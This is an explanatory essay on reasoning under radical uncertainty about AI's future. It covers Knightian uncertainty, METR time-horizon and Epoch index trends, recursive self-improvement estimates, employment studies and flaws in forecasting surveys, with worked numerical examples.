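# Radical uncertainty about the future of AI: how to reason and decide without reliable forecasts

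## What it means that nobody knows

Uncertainty is radical when nobody has well-founded probabilities for the possible outcomes, and some of those outcomes may not have occurred to anyone. Much of what people want to know about the coming years of artificial intelligence (AI) is uncertain in this way, including how AI will affect employment and whether people will stay in control of it. Governments, firms and households still have to make decisions that depend on the answers.

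In *Nobody Knows Anything*, the American journalist Derek Thompson (2026) took the screenwriter William Goldman's line about Hollywood's failure to predict its own hits and applied it to AI. He was writing in February 2026, in the week after Citrini Research published a fictional account of a recession that AI causes in 2028. Shares of many companies named in the story fell the day after it came out.

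Thompson writes that the leading AI laboratories do not know exactly what they are building and economists do not know how to model it, so nobody knows what will happen with AI this year, next year or the year after. In his view, no inner circle has better information. He has talked with laboratory executives, investors and economists, partly off the record, and reports finding the same uncertainty beneath their confident talk, with stories taking the place of knowledge. He does not call the builders stupid or their speculation worthless, and he accepts that they know some narrow truths, such as the rising use of AI in general and of agents (AI systems that carry out tasks of many steps on their own) in particular. He leaves open that the gravest warnings may prove right.

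All this comes from one reporter's summary of conversations that readers cannot check. The slogan also overstates the argument, since anyone who knows that adoption is rising knows something. It is more useful to ask what kind of knowledge is missing, a question economists have argued about for a century.

### Risk, uncertainty and chance

Most later writers start from the distinction between risk and uncertainty that the American economist Frank Knight drew in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). Knight uses "risk" for situations where people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar cases, either by calculation, as with dice, or from past statistics, as with fire insurance. He uses "uncertainty" for situations too close to unique to be grouped in this way.

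A data centre offers examples of both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it runs 10,000 AI processors and that each has a 5 per cent chance of failing within a year, based on past records. The operator expects 500 failures. If failures are independent, the standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) is the square root of 10,000 × 0.05 × 0.95, or about 22, and in roughly nineteen years out of twenty there will be between 456 and 544 failures. Nobody can say which processors will fail, but this hardly matters because the operator can budget for 500 replacements as an ordinary cost. Knight's own example is a champagne maker who loses a steady proportion of bottles to bursting and includes the loss in the price.

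Suppose the same operator considers building a second data centre, believing that demand for AI will triple within six years. Knight discusses a manufacturer in this position, who wonders whether to enlarge his works. The manufacturer can calculate parts of the problem, but he has no set of similar cases in which to count successes. He could create one by treating all factory extensions as alike, but Knight doubts that anyone would act on the result. Instead, the manufacturer forms an estimate and then separately judges how far to trust it. That second judgement looks like a probability, but unlike the 5 per cent, it isn't based on a record of past cases.

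*Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* also has an example that illustrates two later terms. An urn holds three red balls for every black one. A man who knows only that it contains both colours has to bet as though the chance of red were 50 per cent, while a man who knows the proportions puts it at 75 per cent. The two men differ in their epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge, and counting the balls removes it. After the count, there is still a one in four chance of drawing black. This remaining uncertainty is aleatory, which means it comes from chance in the process.

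Tests of AI agents involve both kinds of uncertainty. Suppose an agent succeeds in 7 of 10 attempts at the same programming task (again invented figures). The standard error of the measured success rate is the square root of 0.7 × 0.3 / 10, about 14 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be 55 or 85 per cent. A thousand attempts with the same share of successes would reduce the error to about 1.4 points. This would reduce only the epistemic uncertainty, and the next attempt would still have about three chances in ten of failing.

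Knight saw a difficulty in drawing this distinction. If someone could measure every circumstance of a draw from an urn, the outcome would be certain. Most of the large questions about AI bear little resemblance to such a draw anyway. People lack the knowledge to answer them, and more research won't necessarily supply it in time.

### Keynes, and Kay and King

The British economist John Maynard Keynes treated the same contrast as a matter of degree. In *The General Theory of Employment* (1937), he says that roulette is not uncertain in his sense, life expectancy is slightly uncertain, and the weather is moderately uncertain. His most uncertain examples are the prospect of a European war, the price of copper and the rate of interest twenty years ahead, the obsolescence of a new invention, and the position of private owners of wealth in 1970, then 33 years off. He writes that "we simply do not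 know" about these matters and that there is no scientific basis for calculating any probability.

Keynes's example of an invention becoming obsolete applies directly to AI. A company that buys a new generation of processors has to assume how many years it will be before better ones make them worthless, and that assumption can decide whether the purchase looks profitable. Keynes also wrote that because people have to act, they behave as if they had made a proper calculation, with each advantage and disadvantage multiplied by its probability. A spreadsheet based on a five-year life for the processors can look equally exact whether the figure came from records or from a guess.

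In *Radical Uncertainty* (2020), the economists John Kay and Mervyn King revived the idea under the name used here. They replaced Knight's pair of terms with resolvable and radical uncertainty. Uncertainty is resolvable if people can look up the answer or represent the uncertainty with a known probability distribution. For example, a company can look up how many employees used a chatbot last month, and it can use a known distribution to represent how many processors will fail. Neither method works for what AI will have done to the legal profession in fifteen years, so that uncertainty is radical.

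An event can be radically uncertain even when everyone expects something like it. Kay (2020), in the policy brief *Radical Uncertainty*, uses the coronavirus pandemic as an example. Many people had anticipated a pandemic, and he and King had written that the world must expect one from a virus that did not yet exist. Kay still thinks it makes no sense to ask how probable an outbreak in Wuhan in December 2019 was. A serious accident with an AI system at a bank or a power company would be similar, because people can easily imagine such an accident but have no sound way to estimate the probability of one in a particular place or year. Whether it is still always legitimate to assign a probability is a separate dispute.

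There are also outcomes that nobody has thought of. Kay and King write that people often do not know even the kinds of things that might happen, and Knight briefly allowed for events so revolutionary that one could hardly call failing to expect them an error of judgement. The market episode that prompted Thompson's article is nearly an example. In January 2026, a risk officer at a software company might have listed rival AI products, lawsuits and outages as threats, but would hardly have listed an essay set in 2028. Shares in Datadog, CrowdStrike and Zscaler each fell by more than 9 per cent on the Monday after such an essay appeared.

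### The dispute over what Knight meant

Writers on AI often use "Knightian uncertainty" for situations in which people cannot assign probabilities, as opposed to risk, where they can. This is the usual reading of Knight, but scholars disagree about whether it is what he meant. LeRoy and Singell's *Knight on Risk and Uncertainty* (1987) argues instead that Knight accepted that people always act as if they had subjective probabilities, and that by uncertainty he meant situations in which insurance markets collapse.

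A firm insured against damage by its AI agents may supervise them less carefully, which economists call moral hazard. The firms with the most dangerous agents will also be the most eager to buy insurance, which is called adverse selection. Either problem can ruin the insurer, even when both sides know quite well what counts as an accident.

Langlois and Cosgel (1993), in *Frank Knight on Risk, Uncertainty, and the Firm*, consider LeRoy and Singell's interpretation better than the usual one, but incomplete. Buyers and sellers of used cars differ in what they know about a given car, but they agree on what a bad car is. Langlois and Cosgel argue that uncertainty in Knight's sense begins earlier, when people cannot yet say what the possible outcomes are. In that case, the insurer of AI agents could not list the perils, let alone price them. Kay rejects LeRoy and Singell's interpretation as a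 rewriting of history that denies Knight meant what he plainly said.

Each side can find support in Knight's text. He insists that business people do judge the probability that they are right, as LeRoy and Singell say. He also calls it "fatally misleading" to treat that figure as an objective probability, which supports Kay. Langlois and Cosgel rely on his remark that there is no valid basis for "classifying instances". But when Knight explains the remark, he mostly talks about finding enough similar cases to count. A manufacturer can lack comparable cases and still know that his new factory may succeed or fail. It is therefore safer to credit the full sense of radical uncertainty, in which the kinds of outcome are unknown, to Kay and King than to Knight.

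### Deep uncertainty

Policy analysts have their own term, "deep uncertainty", designed for decisions that several parties make together. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* (Marchau, Walker and colleagues, 2019) adopts a definition from earlier work at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Uncertainty is deep when experts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, how the system works, the probabilities of its main variables, or the value of the outcomes.

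The last item, how to value the outcomes, is missing from the economists' definitions, and it matters for AI. Thompson quotes a thought experiment by Jamie Dimon, the head of the bank JP Morgan. Automated driving could replace about 2 million American truckers, who in Dimon's figures earn $120,000 a year and might find next jobs at $25,000. Together they would lose 2 million × $95,000, or $190 billion a year, but automation would save fuel, time and lives. Two ministers could accept all these numbers and still disagree about whether to allow it. They may also disagree about the model, such as whether cheaper freight would create other work for the drivers, and about the odds that the technology will be ready within ten years.

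A model can also omit a factor that turns out to matter. Marchau and colleagues give the example of the Channel Tunnel between Britain and France. Most forecasts ignored competition from cheap airlines and the price cuts that ferry companies would make in response, and twenty years after the tunnel opened in 1994, it still carried fewer passengers than predicted. They argue that much applied science treats uncertainty as either missing information or random variation. Deep uncertainty is uncertainty that more information cannot reduce enough at the time of the decision. Writing about social change in general, Lempert (2025) says in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* that both experts and decision-makers are sure to be surprised.

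### Four questions in order of difficulty

Some questions about AI are more uncertain than others. Marchau and colleagues set out levels of uncertainty between complete certainty and total ignorance, and call only the fourth "deep". The table adds AI examples to their scheme.

| Level | What people can specify | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One future, clear enough to plan on | Next month's bill for an office's chatbot subscriptions |
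| 2 | Probabilities for the outcomes | Processor failures in a large data centre |
| 3 | A few plausible futures, without probabilities | Which of three draft AI laws a parliament will pass |
| 4a | Many plausible futures and many rival models | AI's effect on employment in five years |
| 4b | Only that they do not know | Whether people would keep control of much more capable systems |

Of the four questions ranked here, the easiest is how AI will score next year on benchmarks (fixed sets of test problems). The test exists, earlier scores form a series, and within a year everybody can see who was right. Even so, the forecasting record suggests that this question belongs nearer level 3 than level 2. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress, on benchmarks and otherwise. Superforecasters, people with an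 outstanding record on geopolitical questions, were among those who underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd's own projections for the end of 2026, which he had presented as a continuation of the trend, were also too slow. Errors that lean so heavily one way mean that the probabilities behind the forecasts were not well founded, even where forecasting is comparatively easy.

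AI's effect on employment in five years is harder to forecast, because it depends on both what the systems can do and how employers, workers and governments respond. Economists disagree even about the recent past. Thompson's survey of the evidence as of February 2026 contrasts a Stanford study, which found a 13 per cent fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs highly exposed to AI, with an Economic Innovation Group report, which found little evidence of an effect on unemployment. Other economists disputed the Stanford team's method. Still, statistical offices regularly count employment in an agreed unit, so the question will eventually get some sort of answer.

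The arrival date of artificial general intelligence (AGI) is harder to forecast than employment in five years, which at least has a fixed date and a settled measure. AGI means AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work, but definitions differ, and two observers could look at the same system and disagree about whether it had arrived. There is also no earlier arrival to base a forecast on. This ranking is debatable, since an early AGI would upset any five-year employment forecast too.

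The last question is whether people would keep control of systems much more capable than themselves. There is no record of such systems from which to estimate how often people would keep control, the models of how they would behave are in dispute, and people may disagree about what should count as control if machines make most decisions with human consent. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario, shows how open the question is. Its stated goal is predictive accuracy, yet after finishing one ending, the team wrote a more hopeful one from roughly the same premises.

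### How far apart informed people stand

Disagreement among well-informed people shows that the evidence has not settled the matter for those who have studied it. It does not prove that nobody knows, since one side may be right. In *The Doomsday Scenario for AI and Jobs*, Thompson (2026) writes that AI divides the people he reads and trusts more than any other subject. The views he describes range from dismissing AI as hype to predicting that it will automate all white-collar tasks within twelve months.

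Two more careful forecasts date from April 2025. Kokotajlo and colleagues predicted that superhuman AI would have a greater impact over the following decade than the Industrial Revolution. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published "AI as Normal Technology", which describes AI as an important technology of a familiar kind, like electricity, the car and the internet. In May 2026, *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026) still treated the choice between such views as the fundamental question.

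The earlier forecast is less certain than its title suggests. In November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note saying that they do not know exactly when AGI will be built. The year 2027 had been their mode, the single most likely year. Their medians, the dates by which they thought AGI had an even chance of having arrived, were somewhat later. Suppose someone gives AGI a 20 per cent chance of arriving in 2027, 15 per cent in 2028, 10 per cent in 2029 and 8 per cent in 2030, with the remaining 47 per cent spread thinly over later years and "never". The mode is 2027, but the median is 2030, when the cumulative probability first passes 50 per cent. This person also thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that AGI will not arrive in 2027.

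Todd's findings count against the expectation that AI systems would improve slowly, but they do less to decide between these two forecasts. Electricity took decades to change how factories worked after engineers had shown what it could do. AI might also spread slowly even if it improves quickly, unless it can speed up its own adoption. Both sides could accept every benchmark score to date and still disagree about how quickly AI will spread.

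## Working out which parts of AI's future can be predicted

Most forecasts of AI extend a measured trend, because AI systems have improved on tests at a fairly regular pace. But trends can mislead in several ways, and some of the most important questions have no trend to extend. More testing would remove only some of these difficulties.

### Extending a trend

The best-known trend comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the measure behind it, the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They timed skilled people on a set of tasks and had AI agents attempt the same ones. For each agent, they fitted a curve relating its chance of success on a task to the time a person needs for it. The agent's 50 per cent time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50 per cent. As METR's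 *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can work alone.

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its measurements, with a time horizon of at least 16 hours. A working month is about 167 hours (a twelfth of a 2,000-hour year), which is a little over 10 times as long, so the time horizon has to double about 3.4 times to reach it. The date depends on the doubling time, and METR (2026) gives three doubling times in the notes to version 1.1 of its measurements. Because 16 hours is a lower bound, the last column of the table shows the result if the true figure was 32 hours, a number chosen for illustration.

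| Models in the fit | Doubling time | From 16 to 167 hours | From 32 to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 22 months | 15 months |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 15 months | 10 months |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 10 months | 7 months |

If we count from May 2026, the third column puts the month-long task in March 2028, the summer of 2027 or March 2027, depending on the doubling time. All three dates are correct extrapolations. Someone who thinks a lasting change in training methods began in 2024 will prefer the shortest doubling time, while someone who suspects a temporary spurt will prefer the longest. The measurements cannot settle this disagreement, because it is about why progress sped up.

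The estimated trend also depends on the choice of tasks. In January 2026 METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and measured 14 models again. Its estimates for two versions of GPT-4, from 2023, fell by 35 and 57 per cent, while its estimate for GPT-5, from 2025, rose by 55 per cent. These changes made the trend steeper, shortening the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, although the two fits used mostly the same models. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly from the old ones in their spread of difficulty.

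Some doublings of task length may also require a larger gain in ability than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's data without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with each doubling. He found that tasks hardly become more difficult for AI systems between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The leading models had passed this easy range by early 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 60 minutes, so it does not explain why doublings have since become faster. METR's central estimates imply a doubling time of roughly 170 days between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and roughly 110 days, on more difficult tasks, between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025.

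A trend of this kind can't be used to predict where growth will stop. METR considered fitting an S-shaped curve, which grows exponentially at first and then levels off, but it has seen no sign of slowing. It warns that small differences in early data would give very different ceilings. For example, if two such curves had hypothetical ceilings of 100 and 1,000 hours, then at a time horizon of one hour the first would be growing at 99 per cent of its initial rate and the second at 99.9 per cent. At 50 hours, the rates would be 50 and 95 per cent. Nobody could have told the curves apart at one hour, given that METR's 95 per cent interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon runs from 170 to 729 minutes.

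### Tests that run out of difficult tasks

Measurements of newer models would help to choose between such curves, but those models pass most of the tasks. If a test contains hardly any tasks longer than 16 hours, a model that succeeds half the time on 40-hour tasks and one that does so on 400-hour tasks will both pass nearly all of it, and a few faulty tasks could decide which scores higher. METR's January set had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had to estimate how long people would take on 26 of them. METR now warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

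In the latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises a report on the update in *MIT Technology Review*. METR added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. Some abilities kept growing exponentially on tasks where a computer can check the answer. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, although the newest models had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks without automatic checks to remain hard to establish.

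Longer tests make it possible to tell strong models apart again. They also change what the trend measures, as the January revision did, which leaves forecasters with fewer comparable measurements for estimating a rate.

### A steadier measure

The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids some of these problems. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale, so the index can keep measuring progress with harder tests once models master the easier ones, and the oddities of any single test count for less. The top score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, and then to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is about 9 points a year over the first 21 months and 14 points a year over the next 21.

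The rate changed once, in 2024 by Epoch AI's estimate, and has been steady since. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. Extending that at 15 points a year, the rate Epoch AI found in data up to December 2025, gives about 166 for September 2026, one point below the actual score. This is good evidence that some things about AI can be predicted. The rate is probably steady partly because there are many developers, so one company's delay matters less when another releases a strong model.

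In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam reports that, among the models METR measured, each doubling of the 80 per cent time horizon went with a rise of about five points in this index. A rise of 14 points a year therefore corresponds to 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 4.3 months, which matches METR's fit since 2023. The two measures partly cover the same models, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks.

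A higher score is good evidence that one model is better than another, but it doesn't show how much better. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, contrasts this with temperature. A rise of one degree Celsius always means the same amount of extra heat, but no measure of AI capability has units of equal size. A forecaster could predict next year's index exactly and still not know what the new models will be able to do.

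The index may also look steady because it covers only public models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that someone who looks only at those models can argue that the rate of progress has barely changed. The argument fails once Anthropic's unreleased models are included. Those models raise the question of whether AI has begun to speed up its own development.

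### When AI speeds up AI research

Developers use AI to write code and run experiments, and better models may help them produce the next models sooner. Many people call this recursive self-improvement, but they disagree about how strong the effect has to be to count.

A simple calculation shows why the strength of the feedback matters. Suppose researchers improve a model by one unit, and the better model helps them gain another r units. That gain leads to another r², and so on. The total is 1 + r + r² + r³ + …, which equals 1/(1 − r) when r is below 1. If r is 0.5, the total is 2, double the original gain. If r is 0.9, the total is 10, and at 0.95 it is 20. When r is 1, every round adds as much as the one before, and the total grows without limit. Above 1, each round adds more than the last.

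Early evidence gives little indication of which case applies. After three rounds, the total is 2.71 if r is 0.9 and 3.31 if r is 1.1, a difference that a noisy test could easily hide. After twenty rounds, the totals are about 9 and 57. The calculation also assumes that r stays constant, although it could fall as researchers use up the easier ideas or rise as AI takes over more of the work. It leaves out how long a round takes, so it can't predict when either total would be reached.

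*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, breaks the feedback loop into separate effects. In a METR note on the paper (2026), two of its authors say the least certain effect is how much the discovery of better algorithms speeds up as models become more capable. They call the paper's estimates of the loop's strength "very loose" and a first draft. They also looked for things that might end an acceleration early, such as shortages of data or computing power. They did not find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and concluded that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

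METR staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause and attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, though it considered that share very uncertain. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent one look faster.

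METR's estimate depends on how one analyses the data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the main calculation, based on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, gave 1.9, while other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When models from all developers were included, the figure was 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models, as possible reasons for the gap.

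Even a reliable figure of 2 would show only how much faster research goes today, whereas r depends on whether each gain leads to another of similar size. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates these questions by dividing the loop into three stages. More capable AI provides more research labour, the extra labour adds to the total research effort, and the extra effort produces more capable AI. He thinks METR's findings make the first stage look much stronger than he had believed. They change his view of the second only slightly, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still hold research back later. He now expects AI to automate AI research sooner, but is only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating.

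Others expect the loop to weaken. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that developers lose more to friction and repetition as they add agents and computing power, so progress will look closer to a straight line than to an exponential. In the calculation above, r would then fall with each round. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think much of the acceleration probably came from developers putting in money and other resources faster. He adds that their work does not settle how much AI itself contributed. None of this evidence shows whether r is above or below 1.

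### Evidence that only the developers hold

Some of the missing information exists but is not public. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public material from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could have shown other developers how to go faster, which would have increased the risks that worried METR. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

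The same company can also give different impressions in public and in private. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes two versions of an August 2026 Anthropic report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below 2 and called that estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of that time was low, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

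Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that such access depends on company policy, and that critics doubt whether METR can act as a check on Anthropic while relying on the company's cooperation. Publishing everything would still leave uncertainty. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together.

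Internal figures can also mislead the people who have access to them. In informal polls, Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because making individuals more productive doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. For example, if AI made half the work in a 100-day research project 12 times faster and left the other half unchanged, the project would still take 50 + 50/12, or about 54 days, which is less than twice as fast.

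### From capability to economic effect

Even if the predicted date for the month-long task were exactly right, employers could not use it to work out how many people they would need. METR gives several reasons. Its time horizons compare AI with a capable newcomer, such as a freelance contractor, and an experienced employee may finish the same task much sooner. Its tasks come mainly from software and related fields, and time horizons in other kinds of work may differ by several orders of magnitude. Most jobs also involve other people and results that a computer cannot score.

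Developers' own records show how much agents' success depends on the setting. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that between March and October 2026, its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent at writing the code that runs finished models. Naam calculates from such data that agents reach 80 per cent success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, whereas benchmark trends would suggest tasks 33 and 41 times as long. The OpenAI figure includes his adjustments for unclear instructions and faulty tools. His comparison is a good reason not to treat benchmark hours as working hours, but the estimated success rate on OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks still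 doubled in seven months.

The economic value of a 50 per cent success rate depends on how much work it takes to check the AI's output and make up for its failures. Suppose someone needs 20 hours to check the AI's work on a 167-hour task, and has to redo the whole task if the AI fails. The expected human time is 20 + 0.5 × 167, or about 104 hours, which saves 38 per cent. If checking takes 80 hours, the expected time is about 164 hours and the saving falls to only 2 per cent, even though METR's time horizon is the same in both cases.

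Customer demand also affects the number of jobs. Suppose AI reduces the labour in each legal contract by 30 per cent, and lawyers lower their prices. If clients then order 20 per cent more contracts, the total work falls to 84 per cent of what it was (0.7 × 1.2). If they order 50 per cent more, it rises to 105 per cent, and law firms need more people than before. Economists can model each step, but they have no tested theory for predicting the number of jobs from an AI system's capability.

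Even measuring what AI has already done to employment is difficult. Other economists disputed the Stanford study's estimate of a 13 per cent fall for young workers. In August 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen updated the study and estimated that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. Their update, whose title begins "No Widespread Displacement", reports a gap for this one group, not a general loss of work.

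Remote work is another possible explanation for this gap. Many jobs that AI can help with are screen work, which people can also do from home. If employers find beginners harder to train at a distance, they may hire fewer of them for these jobs, with or without AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 per cent of the exposed jobs and 20 per cent of the others allow remote work, that remote work reduces young people's employment by 20 per cent where it is possible, and that AI has no effect. Employment would then fall by 16 per cent in the exposed jobs and by 4 per cent in the rest. Someone comparing only these two groups might blame AI for the whole gap of 12 percentage points.

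To separate the two causes, economists have to compare jobs that are equally suited to remote work but differ in their exposure to AI. Few such jobs exist because the two features often go together, and the answer depends on how economists classify each occupation. Anyone forecasting employment five years ahead therefore starts without knowing whether AI's present effect is large or close to zero.

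### Forecasts that change what people do

Unlike weather forecasts, forecasts about AI can affect what they predict, because they reach the people who build, fund and regulate it. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on developers to slow down. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia and President Trump disagreed. Amodei later published a second essay with proposals for legislation, according to thezvi's *AI #197*, and OpenAI suggested a new measure of progress that could help developers pace themselves. If developers do slow down, forecasts of rapid progress may turn out wrong partly because people believed them. Conversely, investors who expect rapid progress can help bring it about by paying for more data centres.

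A forecast can change the chance of the event it predicts, as an example with invented numbers shows. A forecaster thinks some milestone would have a 60 per cent chance of arriving by 2028 if nobody reacted to forecasts. For every 10 percentage points she announces, developers and governments take precautions that lower the chance by 3 points. If she announces 60 per cent, the chance falls to 42 per cent, but if she announces 42 per cent, it is 47 per cent. The only forecast that stays accurate after people react is about 46 per cent (0.6 divided by 1.3). If her forecast instead attracts investment that raises the chance by 3 points for every 10 announced, the accurate forecast is 86 per cent (0.6 divided by 0.7). To choose between these forecasts, she would have to predict how people will respond, and nobody has measured that for AI.

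### Allowing for a wrong model

Every calculation so far rests on a model that could be mistaken. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg (2010) proposed a way to allow for this in *Probing the Improbable*, which deals with unlikely disasters. Let X be the event and A the claim that the argument behind an estimate is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

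A probability estimate that allows for mistakes in the reasoning behind it has two parts. The first is the model's estimate, multiplied by the chance that the reasoning is sound. The second is the probability of the event if the theory, the model or the arithmetic contains a mistake, multiplied by the chance of such a mistake. Suppose an analyst's model of the feedback loop gives a 1 in 1,000 chance of runaway acceleration within two years. She is 90 per cent sure that her reasoning is sound, and she would put the chance at 10 per cent if it is not. The total is 0.001 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or about 1.1 per cent. That is eleven times the model's estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the model is wrong. These numbers are invented, but the same thing happens whenever a model produces a very small probability and people cannot be almost certain that the model is right.

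The formula requires a probability for the case in which the argument fails, and there is often no reference class, or set of comparable past cases, to base it on. This matters more when a forecaster has less trust in the argument. Suppose a trend model gives a 90 per cent chance that the top score on Epoch AI's index will rise by 10 to 20 points over the next year, and she is 90 per cent confident in the model. If she puts the chance at anywhere from 20 to 70 per cent in the case where the model is wrong, her overall estimate only varies from 83 to 88 per cent. Now suppose an economic model gives a 20 per cent chance that AI will reduce employment by more than 5 per cent within five years, and she is 30 per cent confident in it. If she puts the chance at anywhere from 5 to 50 per cent in the case where this model is wrong, her overall estimate varies from about 10 to 41 per cent. The second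 range is wider because her guess about that case has a weight of 70 per cent, compared with 10 per cent in the first example.

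## Checking the record of AI forecasts

How much to trust a forecaster depends partly on how earlier forecasts turned out. In recent years, several groups have asked people for numerical forecasts about AI and later compared them with what happened. Most of the forecasts of AI's test scores were too low, like those Todd compared. Forecasts of job losses were too high, and some predicted dates for human-level AI were too early.

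### Old predictions and where they went wrong

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Predictors most often expected it 15 to 25 years from when they made the prediction, and the newer predictions looked much like older ones that had already failed.

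Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions resembled those of non-experts. In 2016, Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, found that this result came from a spreadsheet error. Armstrong and Sotala had read one column as separating experts from non-experts, but it recorded something about how people arrived at their predictions. They accepted the correction. Their data still show that predictions of "about twenty years away" have a poor record, but not whether experts did better than anyone else.

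### Two wordings, 69 years apart

Published predictions are hard to compare because each author chooses what to predict. AI Impacts instead surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. It asked some of them when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same question about every occupation. The table gives the years by which the combined answers put the chance of each at 50 per cent.

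| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

In the 2023 survey, published in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024), the forecast date for machines being able to do every job was 69 years later than the date for every task. Yet jobs consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. Slow adoption cannot explain the gap, because both versions of the question asked only about what would be feasible. One possible reason is that the version about jobs began with particular ones, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made respondents think of more obstacles. The wording affected the forecasts far more than seven years of news, which moved the date for "every task" by only 14 years.

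About 15 per cent of the researchers invited in 2023 replied. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor mention the risk that those who reply differ from those who don't. They add that averaging many answers does not help if most respondents share the same bias.

Wording also caused trouble in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the Forecasting Research Institute's recurring survey of experts, superforecasters and the public. One question described slow, moderate and rapid progress up to 2030, and *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* objected to making respondents choose among only three scenarios. According to a comment on the panel's launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, respondents had judged which scenario would best match reality, but the institute mistakenly reported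 their answers as the probabilities of the scenarios themselves. The institute promised a correction. The two probabilities can differ widely. To use invented numbers, someone might give the rapid scenario a 25 per cent chance of being the closest of the three but only a 5 per cent chance of coming true in full.

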